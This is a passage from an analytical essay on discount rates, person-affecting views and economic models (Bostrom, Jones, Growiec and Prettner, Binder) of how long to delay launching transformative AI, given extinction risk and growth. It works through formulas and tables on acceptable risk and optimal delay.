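Most people would find the exchange in Arrow's example monstrous, but that reaction supports a limit on what one generation owes the others at least as well as it supports discounting later lives. The two views lead to different decisions. Someone who thinks this generation owes its successors at most ten years of waiting would accept a nine-year delay to raise the chance of survival by half a percentage point. Someone with a combined discount rate of 1 percent would refuse to wait even one year for that gain, but would wait 20 years for a large enough one.

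A third argument appeals to special concern for people close to us. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, notes that moral philosophers broadly agree on a ρ of zero, but suggests that they have overlooked reasons like a parent's for favouring their own child. People alive today are collectively the parents of the next generation but only distant ancestors of later ones, so they may have more reason to care about the next generation than about those that follow.

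If concern for later people halves with each 30-year generation and the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, the combined discount rate is 2.4 percent a year. A one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival then justifies up to five months of delay. But concern for strangers does not fall to zero, so it should level off somewhere. If it levels off at a tenth of its starting value, the same gain justifies almost a year and a half of delay, because the far future keeps some weight.

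As Mogensen reports, Parfit objected that partiality gives no reason to discount grave harms. A father may buy his daughter a present instead of giving the money to strangers, but he may not poison strangers for her benefit. A failed launch would be a grave harm to everyone alive on that day, including children born during the wait, but it is much less clear whether it would harm people who never come into existence as a result.

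Beard and Kaczmarek defend time preference with a different argument, based on who can help. They imagine injured miners in two shafts, joined by a tunnel that people can pass through only from the first shaft to the second. Rescuers in the first shaft should favour the miners beside them, because nobody else can reach those miners, while rescuers in either shaft can reach the miners in the second. Similarly, only people alive now can help people alive now, whereas later generations can also help each other. The argument fails for extinction, because later generations can't prevent a launch that kills everyone before they are born and so depend entirely on the present generation.

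Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that pure time preference barely weakens the case for preventing extinction. They compare survival with efforts to make a distant future slightly better, and discounting does reduce the value of those efforts more. Their conclusion does not hold for delaying AI, which gives up an earlier start for a better chance of survival. A one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival justifies a delay only one-thirtieth as long at a combined rate of 3 percent as at 0.1 percent.

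### Counting only people who exist

A person-affecting view gives the far future little weight without discounting anything. It leaves unborn people out of the calculation, and each year of an existing person's life can still count in full. Beard and Kaczmarek illustrate the view's appeal with a case from the economist Partha Dasgupta. A doctor can save a dying patient, who would live 50 more happy years, or let the patient die and create a new person who would live equally happily for 50 years. Both choices produce the same amount of happiness, but many people feel that the doctor should save the patient.

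On this view, a delay can be assessed by counting deaths. One percentage point of launch risk is equivalent to 80 million deaths among eight billion people, and a year of waiting leads to up to 62 million. Lowering the risk by one point would therefore offset about 1.3 years of delay, if every death is equally bad and a successful launch would have saved everyone who dies during the wait.

A discount rate of 0.8 percent would give the same result because, as Beard and Kaczmarek observe, someone who cares only about people now alive should discount the future at the rate at which those people die. Barnett's judgments are also consistent with this count. He would delay AI by a year to cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to cut it by one. On these figures, the first delay would lose 62 million lives and save 800 million, while the second would lose 620 million and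 save 80 million.

Haggstrom finds Bostrom's choice of this view reckless. Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that the far future matters enormously, and the new paper leaves the far future out. Haggstrom expects Bostrom to tell critics that he was only exploring one perspective, while policymakers read the paper as a case for speed. Haggstrom would require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before any launch.

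Bostrom replied to similar criticism that he does not hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but sees it as one component of a more plausible mixture and thinks it worth knowing what each component implies. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on amenities than on nuclear waste or climate change. This is a fair description of budgets, but a government that cares less about later generations still cares whether they exist, while his model gives no weight to whether they do. In his preface, Bostrom wrote that his analysis of the impersonal view "might never get done".

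Haggstrom's objection about preferences is harder to answer. Bostrom counts how long and how well existing people live, but leaves out most of what they want for the world after them. He replies that concern for children and grandchildren favours a longer wait and concern for parents and grandparents favours a shorter one, so the two roughly cancel. He concedes that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis. No opposite wish cancels it, and existing people hold it, so even a person-affecting view has reason to count it. If everyone minded the end of humanity as much as their own death, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival would justify 2.6 years of delay instead of 1.3.

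A reader of the paper raised a more disturbing objection. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching AI is acceptable even at a 97 percent risk of killing everyone. The model scores that gamble the same as a deal that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that deal an atrocity. Yet it leaves survivors who can have children, while the gamble probably leaves none, so anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer the deal.

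Bostrom answered that the 97 percent figure shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that he never called such a risk acceptable. His later models add risk aversion and other considerations. He also said that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the deal leaves survivors and victims with extremely unequal fates, which some people object to even if everyone had the same chance.

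The point about inequality gives some people a reason to prefer the gamble. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is a weaker reason, because people who launch are also acting, and they know the risk. The more careful models have the same problem. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, if the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32 percent. The matching deal would kill about 2.5 billion people.

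A mixture of the two views may not be stable either. Eight billion people who live for 1,400 years each have about 11 trillion years of life in total. A population of the same size that lasts a billion years has 700,000 times as many. Without discounting, later generations would outweigh existing people even if each later year counted for only a hundred-thousandth as much. Anyone who wants both to matter needs a discount rate, or some other rule that keeps later generations from dominating.

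### Would anyone accept a pause of 10 million years?

Critics of Bostrom's 2003 argument often point to its most extreme implication, that delaying AI for 10 million years would be justified if it raised the chance of survival by one percentage point. Hardly anyone would accept that delay, during which hundreds of thousands of generations would live and die without AI's benefits. If they are right to reject it, some part of the argument is false, but not necessarily the claim that welfare counts equally at all times.

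The refusal also supports only a tiny discount rate. Someone who rejects a delay of 10 million years for one percentage point needs a combined rate above a billionth a year, and someone who rejects 1,000 years needs a rate above 0.001 percent. Only someone who would refuse to wait even ten years needs a rate above 0.1 percent, and few people have firm intuitions about that case.

Other premises are easier to give up. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would almost certainly not survive such a long pause, so the example assumes a level of safety from other disasters that people have no reason to expect. Barnett rejects the assumption that anyone can foresee effects so far ahead. A delay might only postpone a world run by AI, and its benefits might fade over time. In that case, reducing launch risk by one percentage point is worth much less than a hundredth of the long-run future,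 even to someone who does not discount at all. A limit on what one generation owes another would also rule out the pause.

These doubts matter less for the delays of one to ten years that people now propose. Anyone with a combined rate below 0.1 percent would accept a ten-year delay to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, provided the gain is real and lasting. The disagreement that affects policy is between rates that low and rates of 1 to 3 percent. If the years spent waiting are worth little by comparison, completely removing a launch risk of 20 percent would justify a delay of at most 223 years at 0.1 percent, 22 years at 1 percent and a little over seven years at 3 percent.

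## Discounting AI's economic gains when people grow richer

The best delay depends heavily on the quality ratio (k), which measures how much better life would be after a successful launch, whatever the reason for the improvement. If AI improves life mainly by making people richer, k is limited, because extra consumption does less good the more people already have. The Ramsey rule accounts for this through ηg, the product of the curvature of utility (η) and the growth rate (g). Most policy decisions rely on a forecast of g and barely affect it, but launching transformative AI would change it.

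### When the decision sets the growth rate

If η is 2, growth of 2 percent adds 4 percentage points to the discount rate, and growth of 10 percent adds 20.

With a ρ of 1 percent, the consumption discount rate is 5 percent at ordinary growth and 21 percent at AI-driven growth. An extra dollar in twenty years is worth 37 cents today at the lower rate and 1.5 cents at the higher one, because twenty years of 10 percent growth would make people more than seven times as rich.

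Climate economists already let the discount rate vary with growth. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) uses the Ramsey rule to calculate the rate for each year from projected growth. With its values of 0.41 percent for ρ and 1.02 for η, 2 percent growth gives a rate of about 2.5 percent, and 10 percent growth would give 10.6 percent.

The Ramsey rule bases the discount rate on forecast growth, but growth differs with and without AI, and the rule doesn't determine which forecast to use. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year at no risk, η is 2, and future welfare is discounted at 2 percent a year. The extra consumption from AI has an infinite present value at 6 percent, the discount rate without AI, because it eventually grows by more than 6 percent a year. At 22 percent, the rate with AI, it is worth 3.3 years of today's consumption. Comparing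 people's welfare in the two futures directly gives 16.7 years.

### Why the Ramsey rule fails for large changes

The Ramsey rule values every extra dollar as if it were the only one, so it overstates the value of large gains. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, work out the size of this error. If η is 1 (logarithmic, or log, utility), a project that raises consumption by 10 percent in one year looks about 5 percent better than it is. The error grows with the size of the gain, so a doubling of consumption looks 44 percent better than it is, and a 55-fold rise looks more than 13 times as good as it is.

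For a large change, one has to calculate welfare along the whole path with the project and the whole path without it:

gain = sum over all years of e^(−ρt) · [u(consumption with AI) − u(consumption without AI)]

Here u turns consumption into welfare. Its shape already makes each extra dollar worth less than the one before, so ηg no longer appears as a discount rate. Only ρ and any chance of extinction still reduce the weight given to later years.

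Using the wrong method can change whether a policy appears worthwhile. Dietz and Hepburn tested both methods on a plan to hold carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million, using a standard climate-economy model that runs to 2205. With a ρ of 1 percent and an η of 1, the plan raised welfare slightly, but the Ramsey rule implied rejecting it on two of the three growth paths they tried. They warn against relying on such small net benefits, but at an η of 0.5 the error was 25 trillion dollars, roughly 30 percent of the plan's true value. An AI that multiplied growth by five would change the economy far more than that plan would.

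### Jones's simple model

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares whole futures in this way. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by g, and with a yearly probability δ it kills everyone. Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. If humanity survives, N people consume the same amount forever, and expected welfare is

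e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c0 · e^(gT))

where c0 is consumption per person today.

One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g in every later year, and risks losing all of those years with probability δ. Both effects are multiplied by N/ρ, so population and pure time preference cancel. The AI should run until

v(c) = g/δ

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, which for a 40-year-old with 40 years left is $250,000 a year, and he takes consumption per person to be about $40,000.

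With growth (g) of 10 percent and a yearly risk (δ) of 1 percent, g/δ is 10. An extra year of AI then brings a gain of a tenth of a year's consumption and an expected loss of a hundredth of v, or 0.06 today. v rises as people get richer, and the AI should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on η, which Jones writes as γ. The table's row for η = 1.5 is calculated from his formula, and the other rows are his own.

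| η | Consumption multiplied by | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2% |

Under log utility, v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so people must become 55 times as rich before v reaches 10. In this case, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2, v is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, and v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 percent.

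Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", and the results depend strongly on them. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the AI should never run at any η in the table.

The value of life matters as much. A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), uses consumption of $56,000 per person, which lowers v to about 4.5. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the AI should then run for five years under log utility and ten months at an η of 2. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, these times lengthen to 55 years and seven years.

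The same formula gives different answers for rich and poor people. At an η of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would run the AI for 11 years instead of 4.5. Using the American average may therefore make the model too cautious for the world as a whole.

Pure time preference (ρ) cancels only because the model treats both the danger and the growth as immediate. If the danger comes first and the growth builds up over decades, ρ affects the balance between them.

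### A ceiling on welfare

Jones's utility function shows why η matters so much:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

If η is above 1, the part after the plus sign is negative and approaches zero as consumption rises, so welfare can never exceed ū. With an η of 2 and today's v of 6, the function is 7 − 1/c. Welfare today is 6 a year, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. The quality ratio therefore can't exceed 7/6, or about 1.17, however productive AI becomes.

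For other values of η above 1, the highest possible quality ratio is

k = 1 + 1 / [(η − 1) · v]

The limit is 1.33 when η is 1.5 and 1.08 when η is 3. There is no limit when η is 1 or less. A k of 1.17 is just below 1.23, the threshold at which impatience begins to favour an earlier launch in Bostrom's worked case, but above 1.07, the threshold at present death rates.

In Jones's second model, growth compounds over time. Society either adopts AI permanently, with a single immediate chance of extinction, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. Future welfare is discounted by 2 percent a year, a rate that combines time preference, births and deaths. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which adoption is worthwhile if AI makes people richer but does not lengthen their lives. The row for 1.5 again follows from his formula.

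| η | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The 4.9 percent is the earlier gain of 16.7 years of consumption divided by total welfare with AI, which is 342 in the same units. Going from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption adds only about two points to that limit, because fast growth already brings people close to the ceiling on utility. Under log utility, society would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, an implication Jones finds unappealing. His limits are much higher if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra dollars do.

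Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare paths in a similar way and reach far stricter limits when η is 1.5 or 2, though not under log utility. With a ρ of 3 percent and AI growth of 30 percent, they find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of 45 percent under log utility, 0.28 percent at an η of 1.5, and about 0.001 percent at an η of 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028 percent, but their table shows a probability of 0.0028.)

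Most of the gap at the higher values of η comes from how the two models set the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. Welfare in their model is therefore already almost at its ceiling, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption at an η of 1.5 and 47,000 at an η of 2. Jones uses 6 years, based on the value of life in American policy. Growiec and Prettner's tiny limits are therefore much weaker evidence than Jones's, although both models show that a higher η calls for more caution.

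Their results also show that greater patience can strengthen or weaken the case for AI. Under log utility, lowering ρ from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the acceptable risk from 34 to 88 percent. The welfare gap between 30 percent growth and ordinary growth keeps widening, so giving more weight to the distant future strengthens the case for AI. At an η of 1.5, lowering ρ from 3 to 0.2 percent cuts the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent. Ordinary growth also eventually brings people close to the ceiling on utility, so AI mostly gets them there sooner, while extinction loses the whole future.

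### How firm the ceiling is

A ceiling on welfare does not by itself justify caution. At an η of 1.1 welfare is bounded and the highest possible k is 2.7, but in Jones's simple model it is still optimal to run the AI for 22 years, at a total risk of 20 percent. The evidence on η does not rule out values this low. Dietz and Hepburn cite research on reported happiness that puts η just above 1, while several critics of Stern's climate review argued for 2 to 4. Growiec and Prettner note that most estimates from individuals' attitudes to risk are above 1.

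These estimates also differ in whether they measure dislike of risk, dislike of inequality, or the wish to spread consumption evenly over a lifetime. Growiec and Prettner caution that none of these preferences necessarily determines how much extinction risk humanity should accept for the sake of growth.

A fixed ceiling also assumes that growth means more of the goods people already know. In 1800, no amount of money could buy antibiotics or a phone call to a relative abroad. AI could raise the ceiling by creating goods of comparable importance. Raising ū from 7 to 12 would allow a k of 2. A person who expects life after the launch to be many times better must expect AI to provide things that money cannot buy today, or believe that η is below or close to 1.

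### What a year of waiting costs

Adopting AI or rejecting it forever is a large change, but launching it a year later is a fairly small one, so the Ramsey rule can estimate its cost. If AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent, a one-year delay leaves consumption about 8 percent lower in every later year than it would otherwise have been. The loss in dollars grows with consumption, at rate g, while the value of each dollar falls because of ηg. In years of today's consumption, the total loss is about

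0.08 / [r + (η − 1)g]

where g is 10 percent and r is the rate at which welfare loses weight. The loss is proportional to income, so growth adds only (η − 1)g to the rate, and under log utility it adds nothing.

The benefit of waiting can be put in the same units. Jones (2025) calculates that a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of per-person consumption. Reducing a person's risk of death by one percentage point is therefore worth 1.8 years of consumption, or $100,000. The table divides this by the loss from waiting, using an r of 2 percent. The calculation counts only people alive today and assumes that AI does not lengthen lives.

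| η | Loss from a one-year delay, in years of consumption | Delay that one point of risk pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5 months |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 years |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.7 years |
| 3 | 0.4 | 5 years |

Faster growth greatly increases the loss from delay under log utility (η = 1) but barely changes it at higher values of η. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, the loss from a one-year delay would rise from 4 to 14 years of consumption at an η of 1, but only from 0.7 to 0.9 at an η of 2. Forecasts of explosive growth are therefore a strong argument against delay only for people who think η is close to 1.

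### When pausing buys safety

Jones's models do not determine the best date to launch AI. He acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk, and that calculations like his apply once the risk can't be lowered any further.

Houlden, in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds both a pause and ordinary consumption growth of 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. He also spreads the danger over the years in which the AI runs. Ordinary growth alone weakens the case for AI. At an η of 1.01, with Jones's figures of 10 percent growth and 1 percent yearly risk, the AI should run for 15 years instead of 37.

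Ordinary growth also brings ρ back into the answer. Under log utility, the AI in this version should run until

v(c) + g0/ρ = (g − g0)/δ

where g0 is growth without AI. A patient society gives more weight to the ordinary growth that extinction would cut off, so it stops sooner. With the same growth and risk, the AI should run for 16 years at a ρ of 5 percent, ten years at 2 percent and not at all at 1 percent. If η is 2, it should not run unless ρ is above 7 percent.

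Houlden then supposes that a pause makes the AI safer. He assumes AI growth of 30 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, which a six-month pause lowers to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. He finds that the pause raises welfare only when η is low and either the discount rate is low or the reduction in risk is the larger of the two. In the best case, the pause adds 3.3 percent to the value of the future. In the cases where it lowers welfare, the loss is around 0.4 percent.

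He also calculated the best length for a pause and concluded that, with curved utility, it was mostly best not to pause. In August 2025 he reported that an error had made the calculation miss the best solutions, and said that with corrected code, pausing is best in more cases.

In a model with the same ingredients, a long pause can be worthwhile even if a short one adds little. Suppose η is 2, ρ is 2 percent, and each year of pause lowers the yearly risk by about a tenth. Without a pause, the AI should run for 2.4 years. The best plan is to pause for about 14 years, by which time the yearly risk has fallen to a quarter of its original level, and then run the AI for six years. If ρ is 5 percent instead, the best pause is only two to three years and adds less than 0.1 percent to total welfare.

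The ceiling has an even larger effect on the single launch in Bostrom's setting. Suppose η is 2 and a successful launch raises welfare to its ceiling immediately, which is the most that AI could do for consumption. With no gain in lifespan, the time to launch, for humanity as a whole, is when launch risk has fallen to

(1/7) · e^(−0.02t) · (ρ + λ) / (ρ + λ + s)

The 1/7 is the share of the best possible year that people lack today. The factor after it reflects ordinary growth of 2 percent, which shrinks that gap by 2 percent a year even without AI. The table gives the best delay in years for a launch risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

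| ρ + λ | k very large | η = 2, no growth before launch | η = 2, 2% growth before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29 | 47 | 59 |
| 1% | 8 | 26 | 33 |
| 3% | none | 17 | 22 |

At a combined rate of 3 percent, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 22 years. Discounting still shortens the delay, but it has a much smaller effect because each year of waiting loses at most a seventh of the value of a very good year.

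At a rate of 1 percent, launching after 33 years is 21 percent better than launching today, but only 1.4 percent better than never launching. If launch risk fell by only 1 percent a year, ordinary growth would close the gap faster than research reduced the danger, so AI would never be worth launching for consumption alone. These long delays would be shorter if AI raised the ceiling or saved lives.

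### Why lives need a lower rate than dollars

A year of life is worth more in dollars when people are richer, because their years are better and they give up less welfare with each dollar they spend on safety. Measured in consumption, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c), where u(c) is the welfare from a year at consumption c and u′(c) is the welfare from one extra unit of consumption. As consumption grows, u′(c) falls at a rate of ηg, so the value of a year of life rises at about ηg.

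Discounting that value at the full consumption rate cancels the growth term:

e^(−(ρ + ηg)t) · u(c_t)/u′(c_t) = e^(−ρt) · u(c_t)/u′(c_0)

On the right side, only ρ reduces the weight of a later year. The only other term that changes is u(c_t), which rises slowly because later years are somewhat better. An analyst can therefore discount life-years at ρ, or convert them into dollars at their future value and discount the dollars at ρ + ηg. Discounting today's dollar value of a life at ρ + ηg is a mistake.

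The size of that mistake depends on growth. In the table, ρ is 1 percent, η is 2 and a year of life today is worth six years of consumption.

| | 50 years ahead, 2% growth | 20 years ahead, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption discount rate | 5% | 21% |
| Value of a life-year by then, in years of today's consumption | 49 | 375 |
| Its present value | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Present value if it only keeps pace with income | 1.3 | 0.7 |
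| Present value if it stays at 6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With AI-driven growth, a year of life two decades from now is worth 94 percent as much as a year of life today when valued correctly. It would be worth only 1.5 percent as much if its dollar value stayed constant, and about 11 percent if its dollar value rose in proportion to income.

Evidence that people's willingness to pay for safety rises only a little faster than income would not justify discounting lives faster than ρ. One might take it to show that willingness to pay rises more slowly than ηg, but in this framework it would suggest that η is close to 1, which would also lower the discount rate for dollars.

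The choice of discount rate determines how long a delay is worthwhile, because safety research protects future years of life. At a rate of 1 percent, a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival justifies a year of delay, even if the years spent waiting are worth very little compared with those future years. A planner who applied the 21 percent rate for dollars to those years of life would wait only 17 days.

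## Hazard and mortality rates that the decision itself changes

The calculations for humanity as a whole have so far used the same hazard rate (λ) before and after the launch. A successful launch might lower that rate, because capable AI could help prevent pandemics and wars. It might also lower the rate at which individuals die. Both rates affect how much the future is worth, so launching and waiting may need different discount rates.

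### A hazard that lasts and a hazard that ends

A constant extinction hazard works like a discount rate because a benefit in year t exists only if people are still alive then. At Stern's hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the expected value of that benefit is its full value multiplied by e^(−0.001t). Someone who saw no risk of extinction but had a rate of pure time preference, ρ, of 0.1 percent a year would multiply by the same number.

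An extinction hazard is equivalent to a constant discount rate only if the hazard never changes. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years, so benefits that far away count for almost nothing. If people instead eliminate the danger after a century, humanity has a 90.5 percent chance of surviving that century, and the chance doesn't fall any further afterwards. Benefits in year 1,000 and in year 1,000,000 then both lose 9.5 percent of their value.

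In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give the probability of survival as e^(−X), where X is cumulative risk, the sum of the hazard over all years. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if X is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero. In their worked example, today's hazard is about 0.1 percent, to match Stern. It rises for another 25 years, then declines as a richer society spends more on safety. Humanity survives with a probability of about 65 percent, so the remaining danger reduces the expected value of a very long future by about 35 percent. Discounting at 0.1 percent for ever would remove nearly all of that value.

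How much delay is worthwhile depends on whether AI is what ends the hazard. If a successful launch would end it, each year of waiting adds a 0.1 percent chance of losing everything, so a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival offsets about ten years of delay. If the hazard will end in a century with or without AI, launching later doesn't increase humanity's exposure to it. The only loss is then the years of delay themselves, and in a future of a million years the same gain offsets about 10,000 years of delay.

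### Individual deaths and extinction

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner leave out pure time preference and ask what discount rate follows from mortality alone. A person who cares only about their own life has no reason to distinguish between dying alone and dying with everyone else, but the paper shows that the distinction matters once people care about their descendants.

Suppose 0.8 percent of people die each year and the annual extinction hazard is 0.1 percent. A selfish person discounts at the sum, 0.9 percent. A family that counts all its members equally subtracts the birth rate from that sum. If births exactly replace deaths, the family discounts at the extinction hazard alone, 0.1 percent. Growiec and Prettner also consider a gene's chances of being passed on. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so births make up for about half of the deaths and the rate is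 roughly 0.5 percent.

Growiec and Prettner also find, as their title indicates, that people who come to believe the extinction hazard is higher discount the future more and so have less reason to protect it. If the lasting hazard is ten times as high, the same gain in the chance of survival is worth a tenth as much. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps explain why governments spend so little on preventing extinction.

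They allow one exception, for measures that people expect to lower the hazard itself, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI. This exception is large, because the paradox arises only if the danger continues after people have paid for safety. If safety work ends the danger, it also restores the long future that makes survival valuable.

### When launching lowers mortality

Jones reaches his low limits on acceptable extinction risk by assuming that AI makes people richer without lengthening their lives. He also considers an AI that cuts mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With AI-driven growth of 10 percent, the highest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent at an η of 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent at an η of 3.

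Jones then asks what happens if society becomes more patient. In his model, future welfare loses weight at a yearly rate of

r = ρ − b + m

where b is the birth rate and m is mortality. Births lower the rate because each new person's welfare counts too. The table shows the highest acceptable risk at an η of 2 for an AI that makes consumption infinite at once.

| ρ − b | Mortality stays at 1% | AI halves mortality |
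|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91.2% |

If AI only makes people rich, a more patient society should be more cautious. Even infinite consumption would raise welfare by at most a sixth, while extinction would destroy a future that a patient society values more. If AI also halves mortality, a more patient society should instead take more risk, accepting almost any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones calls surprising.

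Launching AI lowers the discount rate, r, because people would live longer. In the patient case, r is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. A constant stream of welfare has a present value of 1/r, which is 182 years without AI and 2,000 years with it. Because the present value is eleven times as large with AI, launching is justified at an existential risk of up to ten in eleven, or 91 percent. In the less patient case, the rates are 2 and 1.5 percent and the present values are 50 and 67 years, which justifies a risk of up to 25 percent. Infinite consumption raises that limit to 30.4 percent. Using 2 percent for both options would leave out the benefit of longer lives and reduce the 30.4 percent to 7.1 percent.

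### How much depends on births

Most of the extra value in the patient case comes from additional people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so each life saved adds a person and, in time, that person's descendants. An ordinary death therefore means the loss of future people, as extinction does on a larger scale. Halving mortality raises population growth by half a percentage point a year forever, so after 1,000 years there would be about 150 times as many people as without AI.

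Jones recognises the concern and checks it by assuming that a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling life expectancy then justifies a risk of up to 50 percent, and he concludes that the fixed birth rate is not important. But the population still doubles in his check. A stricter test would let births fall as people live longer. The table applies his formula to that case, with infinite consumption and an η of 2. The column headings give ρ − b before births respond.

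| Response of the birth rate when AI halves mortality | ρ − b = 1% | ρ − b = −0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| No change for a century, then falls as much as mortality did | 26.2% | 34.9% |
| Falls half as much as mortality | 18.8% | 47.1% |
| Falls nine tenths as much | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Falls as much as mortality | 7.1% | 3.1% |

In the last row, the same number of people are alive in every year with and without AI. People live longer but fewer are born, so total welfare does not rise. The acceptable risk therefore returns to the figures for an AI that only makes people rich, and greater patience again lowers it. If births fall by less than 94 percent as much as mortality, however, greater patience still raises the acceptable risk.

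A view on which longer lives bring no gain may be mistaken, since most people want to go on living and would not regard a newborn stranger as a replacement. On a person-affecting view, future births do not count, so r is ρ + m. Cutting ρ from 1 percent to zero then raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 52.4 percent if AI halves mortality, and lowers it from 7.1 to 4.8 percent if it does not. The reversal that surprised Jones can therefore occur without population growth, although an acceptable risk as high as 91 percent requires it.

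These are also limits for a choice between launching now and never launching. If waiting makes AI safer, the best time to launch is when launch risk has fallen to

(r0 − r1/k) / (r0 + s)

This is Bostrom's threshold with r0 as the full discount rate before the launch and r1 as the rate after it. Suppose launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and AI halves mortality without changing births. Society should then wait about 13 years in the less patient case, until the risk is 5.3 percent, and 14 years in the patient case, until it is 4.6 percent.

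A society that would accept a 91 percent risk rather than give up AI for ever should still wait until the risk is below 5 percent, because a year's delay loses only about half a percent of the gain, while never launching would lose all of it.

### Binder's balance between safety and exposure

A launch could lower the extinction hazard as well as mortality. Births can't offset this benefit, because nobody is left to replace an extinct humanity. Bostrom cites a minimal model of this case that Binder published in 2021. It asks only how likely humanity is to come through, and assumes that no danger remains after a successful launch. Humanity must survive until the launch and then survive the launch itself, which happens with probability

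e^(−λt) · (1 − P(t))

Waiting raises this probability as long as the chance of a safe launch, 1 − P, grows by a larger proportion each year than the hazard takes away. With steady safety progress, the time to launch is when launch risk has fallen to

λ / (λ + s)

Bostrom summarises the condition as the proportional rate of safety improvement equalling the background hazard, λ. This is correct if "safety" means the chance of a safe launch, but λ should not be compared with s, the rate at which launch risk falls. If risk falls from 20 to 18 percent in a year, the chance of a safe launch rises from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent. That is 25 times Stern's hazard of 0.1 percent, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. If risk keeps falling by a tenth each year, the gain shrinks with it and equals Stern's hazard once launch risk is just below 1 percent.

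The table shows results for a launch risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The lowest hazard is an upper estimate of natural extinction risks that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite.

| Hazard before the launch (λ), per year | Launch risk at the best date | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 93 years |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
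| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |

Launching at once is best if the hazard is above about 2.6 percent a year. A government that fears its own destruction more than humanity's might use a higher hazard than the one that applies to everyone. If it thinks an enemy has a 1 percent chance of destroying it each year, and that AI would protect it, it would launch at a risk of 8.7 percent. That is more than nine times the risk that would be acceptable for humanity at Stern's hazard.

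The formula also implies that if research achieves nothing, humanity should launch at once, however dangerous that is. A constant hazard makes extinction eventually certain, so even a 1 percent chance of escaping it is an improvement. This argument fails if the hazard would decline without AI. Suppose it stays at 0.1 percent a year for a century and then disappears. Never launching then gives humanity a 90.5 percent chance of survival. If life without AI would be about as good, a launch risk above 9.5 percent is not worth taking.

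Binder's model leaves out pure time preference (ρ), which changes how much the hazard matters. If a launch would end Stern's hazard but leave life no better than before (k = 1), ending the hazard would alone justify a launch risk of 0.94 percent when ρ is zero and 0.86 percent when ρ is 1 percent. If life after the launch is twice as good and ρ is 1 percent, the best delay is 12.9 years when the launch ends the hazard and 13.7 years when it does not. A safer world is a minor reason to launch for someone with a ρ of 1 percent, but it can be the main reason for someone who does not discount at all.

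### Danger from time and danger from progress

In Binder's model, one danger grows with every year of waiting and the other comes from a single step. Gan makes the same division for a series of AI models, between state hazard, which is the monthly danger from a model in use, and step hazard, which is the danger of building a stronger model. Step hazard depends on the size of the advance, not its speed. Developing AI more slowly spreads the same advances over more months, so total step hazard stays the same while total state hazard rises.

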